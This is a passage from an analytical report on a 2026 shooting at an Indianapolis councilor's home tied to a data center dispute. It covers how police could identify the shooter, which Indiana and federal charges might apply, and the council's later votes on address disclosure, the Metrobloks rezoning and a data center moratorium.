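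The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that lobbies for data centers in Washington, made a broader version of the same argument. In a statement quoted by the energy news site Heatmap, its co-chairs, former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves, said opponents were using "increasingly heated and false language" and added, "This rhetoric has consequences." Heatmap's writer disputed the word "false", since data centers can affect the environment and the cost of living, but agreed that anger was building online. Heated language may make violence more likely in general, but the coalition could not know whether it had done so here because nobody had identified the shooter.

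Jordyn Abrams, the extremism researcher quoted by the Associated Press, described data centers as a target for several kinds of extremist. This helps explain why the FBI would take an interest, but it does little to identify who came to Gibson's door.

The Soufan Center (2026), a research organization that studies security threats, tracked the same trend in social media posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It counted both explicit threats and ordinary opposition. The volume surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterward. The center found that the posts mostly follow events, so some of the April surge could be a reaction to the attack on Gibson's home rather than a sign of the anger behind it. To use these posts as evidence, detectives would need one from before 6 April that they could trace to a person who was near the house that night.

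### How police could identify the shooter

IMPD has not said which tests it ran on the evidence its technician collected, so the methods described here are the usual ones for a shooting like this. WIBC's August report gives some idea of what works in Indianapolis. Investigators in the four murder cases credited a mix of public tips, surveillance footage, DNA and ballistics technology.

A gun's firing pin and breech, the metal face that holds the cartridge in place, leave marks on each casing. A technician scans the casing and uploads the images to the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, a federal database, which returns the most similar casings from other scenes. An examiner then compares the actual casings under a microscope. A match links two shootings to one gun but does not identify who fired it. For that, police need evidence from the other case, which may include a witness,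 a video or an arrest. If the gun fired at Gibson's home had never been used in another recorded shooting, the search would return nothing useful until police recovered the gun. They could then trace it from the manufacturer to its first retail buyer, who might since have sold it or had it stolen.

Detectives would first look for a person or car near the house between 12:45 and 12:50 a.m., the window Gibson gave. A doorbell camera rarely shows a readable face from across a street at night, but it may show which way a car left. With a direction and a time, police can check cameras on larger roads and automatic license plate readers along the way. They can also get a court order for records of phones that connected to nearby cell towers. These records will include many people who were driving home or asleep. A car and a phone that both arrived shortly before the shots and left shortly after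 would be a much stronger lead than either one alone.

Laboratories use different chemicals to find fingerprints on a plastic bag and a paper note. Superglue fumes stick to the residue of a print on plastic, and ninhydrin turns the amino acids in sweat purple on paper. An examiner would first rule out prints from Gibson, the officers and anyone else who had handled the bag, then search for the remaining prints in state and federal databases. A print on the note would be better evidence than one on the bag, because a bag from a kitchen drawer could carry the prints of a whole household.

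Skin cells on the bag or the paper may contain enough DNA for a profile, though people often leave too little or leave it mixed with someone else's. Indiana takes DNA samples from people arrested for or convicted of felonies. A shooter with no felony arrest would probably not be in the database, and police would then have to identify a suspect before they could compare the DNA.

Handwriting evidence looks less promising. The note has only 13 letters, all capitals, and capitals differ less from person to person than joined writing does, so an examiner would have little to compare. A finding that somebody "could have" written it would not be enough to convict them.

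Prints, DNA and handwriting could show who touched or wrote the note, but a jury would still have to be sure that this person fired the gun or helped whoever did. Gibson's account suggests that someone left the note and fired the shots in one visit, but he did not see it happen. Moneywise, citing his interview with the Indianapolis Star, reported that he heard several loud bangs, left the lights off and went back to bed. He noticed the bullet holes hours later, on his way home from the gym. The prosecutor would therefore want evidence that placed the same person at the door with a gun, such as video, a matching weapon or a confession.

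### The state charges

Three Indiana offenses could fit the reported facts, and the prosecutor could charge one of them, criminal recklessness, at either of two felony levels. The table gives the penalties and the deadlines for filing charges. The advisory sentence is the statutory starting point, and a judge can go above or below it within the range. A judge can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each of these felonies.

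| Offense | Level | Prison term | Advisory sentence | Deadline to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal recklessness by shooting into an inhabited dwelling | 5 | 1 to 6 years | 3 years | April 2031 |
| Criminal recklessness while armed with a deadly weapon | 6 | 6 months to 2½ years | 1 year | April 2031 |
| Intimidation while drawing or using a deadly weapon | 5 | 1 to 6 years | 3 years | April 2031 |
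| Attempted murder | 1 | 20 to 40 years | 30 years | None |

The deadlines in 2031 come from Indiana's five-year limit for lower-level felonies. Time the accused spends living outside the state or hiding from the authorities doesn't count toward the limit. If DNA analysis produces enough evidence for a Level 5 felony charge only after the deadline has passed, the prosecutor gets an extra year to file it. That exception could matter here because a person whose DNA is on the bag may not enter the database until police arrest them for something else.

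The prosecutor would have two years to add a misdemeanor charge of criminal mischief for the damage to the door, but it would make little difference beside the felony charges.

### What a prosecutor must prove for criminal recklessness

Section 35-42-2-2 of the Indiana Code makes it a crime to recklessly, knowingly or intentionally do something that creates a substantial risk of bodily injury to another person. The basic offense is a misdemeanor, but it becomes a Level 6 felony if the offender is armed with a deadly weapon and a Level 5 felony if the offender shoots a firearm "into an inhabited dwelling".

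Recklessness means a plain, conscious and unjustifiable disregard of the harm that might result. The prosecutor would not have to show that the shooter meant to hurt anyone or was targeting Gibson. Anyone who fires about 13 shots at the front door of a house at 12:45 on a Monday morning must realize that people are probably inside. A claim that the shots were only meant to frighten Gibson would not help the shooter, because a person can intend to frighten someone and still disregard the risk of hitting them.

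The defense would have a stronger argument on whether the shooting created a substantial risk. Indiana appeals courts have overturned convictions for this offense where nobody was in or near the line of fire. A lawyer could point out that Gibson and his son were in bed and that the bullets hit the front door. But a bullet can pass through a door and several interior walls, and the shooter could not have known that nobody would be standing in the hall. The dining table where the boy had played the day before was a few steps from where the bullets struck. A jury would probably find that the risk was substantial.

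If every bullet stopped in the door, a defense lawyer might also dispute the word "into", arguing that the shooter fired at the house but not into it. That argument is less likely to succeed because WRTV reported in late May that "the doors and walls of his home have been repaired", which suggests that at least some bullets went past the front door. WRTV didn't specify whether these were inside or outside walls, so the prosecutor would want the technician's photographs, the path of each bullet and any bullets that police recovered indoors. Even if the argument succeeded, the Level 6 version would still apply, since the shooter was plainly armed.

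So the prosecutor's main problem would be to prove who fired. Given a reliable identification, the conduct fits the Level 5 offense closely.

### Intimidation

Intimidation, under section 35-45-2-1, means communicating a threat with one of several purposes, two of which fit this case well. The shooter may have wanted Gibson to do something against his will, such as drop his support for the data center, or to fear retaliation for something lawful he had already done, such as speaking for it on 1 April. The law also covers some threats meant only to make a person afraid that the threat will be carried out. Using a deadly weapon while committing the offense raises it from a misdemeanor to a Level 5 felony.

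The note's wording is not a threat by itself, but under Indiana law a threat can be an intention, expressed "by words or action", to injure a person or damage property. The prosecutor would argue that the gunfire and the note together were a warning to Gibson that it might happen again if he kept supporting data centers. A defense lawyer could answer that the shooting was over and that there is no promise of another in the note. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because it is hard to think of another reason to leave a political demand beside a door with bullet holes in it.

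This charge depends on the note much more than criminal recklessness does. If the court excluded the note, or if the jury doubted that the shooter had left it, the prosecutor would lose most of the evidence of purpose. The defense could argue that someone else left the bag during the night, in the hours between the shots and Gibson's discovery. That is far-fetched, because a stranger would have had to walk up to a shattered door with a prepared note and tell nobody about the damage, but prints or DNA from the bag would help to rule it out.

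Indiana law generally caps consecutive prison terms at seven years in total when the crimes form a single episode and the most serious is a Level 5 felony, so a second Level 5 conviction might not double the sentence.

### What a prosecutor must prove for attempted murder

Attempted murder is a much more serious charge and much harder to prove. Indiana defines murder as knowingly or intentionally killing someone. For an attempt, the prosecutor must show that the accused took a substantial step toward the killing. Since the Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Spradlin v. State* (1991), the prosecutor must also show that the accused specifically intended to kill, and knowing that the shots might kill somebody is not enough. Firing the gun would easily count as a substantial step, so the dispute would be about intent.

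Prosecutors rarely have direct proof of what someone intended. Indiana courts allow a jury to infer an intent to kill when a person uses a deadly weapon in a way likely to cause death, and firing at somebody is often enough. The prosecutor in this case could point to the choice of Gibson's home, to the hour, when he was almost certain to be there, and to the thirteen shots, which are harder to explain as a warning than one or two would be.

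But nothing public indicates that the shooter saw Gibson or thought he was behind the door. Most people are in bed at that hour, and someone trying to kill a sleeping man would have more reason to aim at a bedroom window or break in. No report mentions an attempt to enter the house or draw Gibson to the door.

The note is also some evidence against an intent to kill, though it is not decisive. A demand makes the most sense if the recipient is alive to comply, and Gibson still had the power to call the project down. But the shooter could have meant the note for other officials or left it without thinking this through. A jury might still conclude that the shooter wanted to terrify Gibson and did not care whether he died. That would be very serious recklessness, but under *Spradlin* it is not attempted murder.

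The prosecutor's case for intent to kill would be far stronger if the shooter had written to a friend about wanting Gibson dead, had rung the doorbell before firing, or had seen someone moving behind the glass. Shots grouped at chest height would also support that intent better than shots scattered across the frame or aimed low.

The prosecutor could file an attempted murder charge alongside the lesser ones and let a jury decide. A conviction for criminal recklessness looks much more likely on the facts known so far.

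### Federal law

Federal prosecutors would have a harder time finding a charge that fits. The main federal laws against assaulting or threatening officials protect people who work for the federal government, and a city-county councilor does not. The Hobbs Act, a federal extortion law, covers some violence meant to coerce people, but it requires an attempt to obtain property. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that pressuring a government lawyer to recommend an investment did not meet that requirement. A charge based on pressuring a councilor to oppose a rezoning would probably fail for the same reason.

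Two other possible charges depend on the shooter's criminal record and travel. If a past felony conviction barred the shooter from having a gun, federal prosecutors could charge illegal possession, which carries up to 15 years in prison. If the shooter crossed a state line intending to harass or intimidate Gibson, the federal stalking law could apply, with up to 10 years in prison when the offender uses a dangerous weapon.

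The attack may well meet the federal definition of domestic terrorism, which covers acts dangerous to human life that break state or federal criminal law and appear intended to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion. Congress has attached no penalty to that definition, so prosecutors cannot charge anyone with "domestic terrorism" itself and have to use other offenses. Still, in a domestic terrorism case, a federal judge in a district where related activity may have occurred can issue a search warrant for property in another district, which would help the FBI if it needed to search property outside Indiana.

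## What the council did from May to December 2026

In early June, the council voted to remove members' home addresses from their public ethics forms, its only known lasting response to the shooting. Between May and December, it also approved the Metrobloks rezoning and then voted to stop new data centers until the end of 2027. Both decisions came out of a dispute that began well before April, and no councilor appears to have cited the shooting as a reason for either.

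### Home addresses on the ethics forms

All 25 councilors file a disclosure form every year so the public can look for conflicts of interest. According to Mirror Indy (2026), the form covers a councilor's employer, a spouse's employer, financial interests in companies that do business with the city, gifts worth more than $100 and board seats. Anderson reported that councilors also had to disclose where they lived and worked, and any city payments of more than $5,000 to their employer.

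A few years ago, anyone who wanted to see one of these forms had to file a public records request. In 2024 the council passed an ordinance that made them easy to find online, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Council OKs revised elected-official pay, ethics disclosure ordinances*. The council acted after the Indianapolis Star reported that councilors' employers had received city contracts worth millions of dollars. The home addresses presumably went online too.

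Councilor Jessica McCormick, a Democrat who had helped to amend the 2024 ordinance, sponsored the proposal to remove councilors' home addresses again from the ethics forms and the city's website. WRTV reported that councilors' business addresses and phone numbers would stay public. Neither newsroom mentioned any change to the financial questions.

The council's Ethics Committee backed the proposal 4–1 on 27 May. Frank Mascari, one of the committee's three Democrats, cast the vote against, so at least two of its three Republicans must have voted in favor. WRTV expected the full council to take up the proposal on 1 June. Later that month, Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* reported that councilors had voted to remove the addresses "in response" to the attack on Gibson's home. Axios gave no tally, so it is unclear whether anyone joined Mascari in opposing the change.

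Mascari called what had happened to Gibson terrible but said, "I'm not going to hide in this low-level political position that I'm in." He told WRTV that councilors needed to be open with their constituents and that people came to his business two or three times a week for help.

McCormick replied that residents could still reach councilors in all the ways they had before, but that going to a councilor's house was not one of the better ways. She wanted a clear barrier between members' private lives and their public roles. Councilor Josh Bain, a Republican, denied that anyone was hiding and blamed the political climate. He said he had received death threats, pipe bomb threats and threats of swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home).

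McCormick had the better argument about access, because Mascari's own example was of people visiting his business, and the proposal kept business addresses public. A stronger argument for publishing home addresses, which Mascari does not make in either report, is that residents can use them to check that a councilor lives in the district, as state law requires. Residents can probably still check this. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican, pointed out that members' addresses still appear on other forms, and candidates normally give a home address when they file to run.

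Hart said the change was "not necessarily going to be the saving grace on protecting us as councilors". Gibson supported the proposal but told WRTV that "this is not a true safeguard because you can still Google someone's address". He called it one way to keep his family safe. He said that before the attack he had wanted constituents to know everything about him, including where he lived.

The change probably does little for Gibson, since whoever shot at his house already knows where it is. It may do more for future council members whose addresses have never appeared on a city page. There is no public evidence that the shooter used an ethics form to find the house, so we can't know whether the rule would have made a difference in April.

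On 23 July the Ethics Committee discussed asking councilors to disclose more, including their pay, their stakes in companies that do business with the city or lobby it, and any travel or meals those companies provide. It also considered barring councilors from signing nondisclosure agreements about city projects. These ideas were unrelated to the shooting. Some came from Councilor Jesse Brown, a Democrat, after Mirror Indy and the Indianapolis Star investigated Mayor Joe Hogsett's record on transparency. The committee postponed further discussion to a later meeting, and councilors did not cut back other kinds of disclosure.

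### Security and threats after April

Extra security was in place in the week of the shooting, but no outlet appears to have reported a permanent change, such as new screening at the door, guards for councilors or money for home security. Officials often don't disclose such measures, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Bain's remarks in May suggest that Gibson was not the only councilor with reason to worry. In the parts Anderson published, Bain did not say when he received the threats or whether any concerned data centers, so his remarks don't establish that the threats resulted from the shooting or were part of the same campaign.

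Gibson talked about the attack again in late May, when WRTV reported that it still weighed on him, though he said it did not shake him. "I think at the end of the day, it's ok to disagree," he said, but he said political violence was never acceptable. Calling the attack political violence assumes that the note gives the real motive, which IMPD does not appear to have said publicly.

### The 4 May vote on Metrobloks

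The council approved the Metrobloks rezoning four weeks after the shooting, with nobody under arrest. Gibson had not used the call-down, so the rezoning reached the council without a separate hearing.

Brown, whose own district covers parts of downtown and the near east side, moved to pull the rezoning from the agenda, which would have delayed the decision until the council had heard from the public. The motion failed, and Mirror Indy (2026) explained that only Gibson could make that request. After the meeting, Brown said that no answer would make everyone happy and asked why the council would not "err on the side of just calling for a vote".

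The shooting probably did not change this outcome, and if the person who left the note hoped to stop this data center, the attempt failed. Gibson had ruled out a call-down before the attack and kept to that decision.

At the same meeting, Brown introduced a resolution urging the Metropolitan Development Commission to stop approving "high-impact data centers" until the city had adopted standards for them. It passed unanimously, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026). The resolution was only a recommendation, so the commission could ignore it.

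Councilors had let one data center through and asked for a halt to others on the same night. The resolution concerned future approvals, so the two decisions conflicted less than they might seem to. The vote on the resolution was unanimous, so Gibson did not vote against it. Rules for telling good data centers from bad ones would fit the view he had taken since January.

### The moratorium on new data centers

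City planners had published draft rules in April that proposed a special zoning district for data centers, with round-the-clock noise limits and minimum distances from places such as schools and churches. Every project would need a full rezoning and a public hearing, so a developer could not avoid the council by asking only for variances, as Sabey Data Centers had done in Decatur Township.

The commission was to hold hearings on the draft on 20 May and 3 June, but planning staff asked for more time both times. A binding moratorium looked unlikely at that stage. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Brown and another Democrat, Crista Wells, wanted one, but that most councilors had not publicly backed the idea.

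In July, Council President Maggie Lewis proposed pausing new approvals until 31 December 2027. She said officials needed the time to write zoning regulations. The council's Metropolitan and Economic Development Committee voted 10–3 to recommend the pause (WFYI, 2026). Brown voted for it but said the city should have acted in 2025, when residents of Franklin Township were fighting Google's proposal.

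The full council passed the moratorium 23 to 1 on 10 August. Lewis again said it would give councilors time to work on the rules, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. Critics thought the draft did too little about health and the environment. By then at least 17 Indiana counties had adopted temporary moratoriums, up from a dozen in June, and two more had banned data centers outright.

None of the councilors quoted on the moratorium mentioned the attack on Gibson's home. The shooting isn't needed to explain why they wanted a pause, since six of them had already urged Metrobloks to hold off in February and residents had been protesting for months. The published reports do not fully explain why so many more councilors supported a binding pause in August than in May, but the spread of moratoriums in other counties and the slow progress of the zoning rules are plausible reasons.

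Hart cast the only vote against the moratorium, so Gibson must have either voted for it or not voted. Hart wanted clear development standards instead, and argued that the city could always ask a developer for stricter commitments. He also supports a data center that DC Blox plans to build in his district.

Councilors also added a definition of "data center" to the zoning code that night. It covers facilities used primarily to store, manage, process and transmit digital data, including those that train AI systems or provide cloud computing. An office with a server room for its own business would not count. Brown had also wanted to remove members of the commission, accusing some of them of ignoring communities when they approved data centers. The council voted 17 to 7 against adding his proposal to the agenda, according to WFYI's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026).

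The moratorium still needed the commission's approval. The commission approved it 6-0 on 19 August, and it took effect immediately, according to Blanchard (2026) and WFYI's *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (2026). Hogsett, who appoints five of the nine commissioners, had said he supported the moratorium.

Hart asked the commission at its meeting to send the measure back. He warned that the pause would last until 2028, when a new council would take office knowing less about data centers than the current one, while developers would have learned more. Councilor Dan Boots, a Democrat, answered that the council had voted 23-1 and that Hart had cast the only vote against the measure. This did not address Hart's argument. A better answer is that the moratorium also sets up a committee of experts and residents to study the size, height, noise and environmental effects of data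 centers, and the next council can start from its findings if the committee does its work well. Hogsett proposed $150,000 for the committee in his 2027 budget.

The moratorium does not affect Metrobloks. State law protects developments that a city has already approved, WFYI reported, and the same protection covers the Sabey project in Decatur Township and the DC Blox project, which won approval in July. Commissioner Brian P. Murphy asked on 19 August whether the pause would apply to those earlier projects. Nine days earlier, the council had rejected an amendment to address this explicitly.

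By then, Metrobloks was negotiating with the city over tax breaks. The commission had planned public hearings for 19 August on two tax abatement proposals for the project, but moved them to 16 September.

### Election challenges to Gibson and other councilors

Opponents of the data centers have also turned to the 2027 city elections. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (last updated 4 December 2026) covers the challenges to sitting members. In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition, which had opposed the Metrobloks project, warned that Gibson and others who seemed to go against their constituents' wishes on data centers could face a fight at election time.

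The warning was about votes, unlike the threat at Gibson's door. In April, Minority Leader Brian Mowery had told frustrated residents to use their votes.

The primary is in May 2027, less than six months after the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Pair of Vop Osili's proposals pass committee, preview mayoral outlook* (2026) appeared in late November. Osili, a former council president who planned to run for mayor, was one of the six councilors who signed the February statement on Metrobloks. The primary may matter more for Gibson than the general election in November 2027, because his part of the city votes heavily Democratic.

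If Gibson lost his seat, District 8 would have a different representative when the moratorium runs out, but his loss would not undo the rezoning the council has already approved. Candidates cannot file for the primary until January 2027, so the list of challengers could still change.
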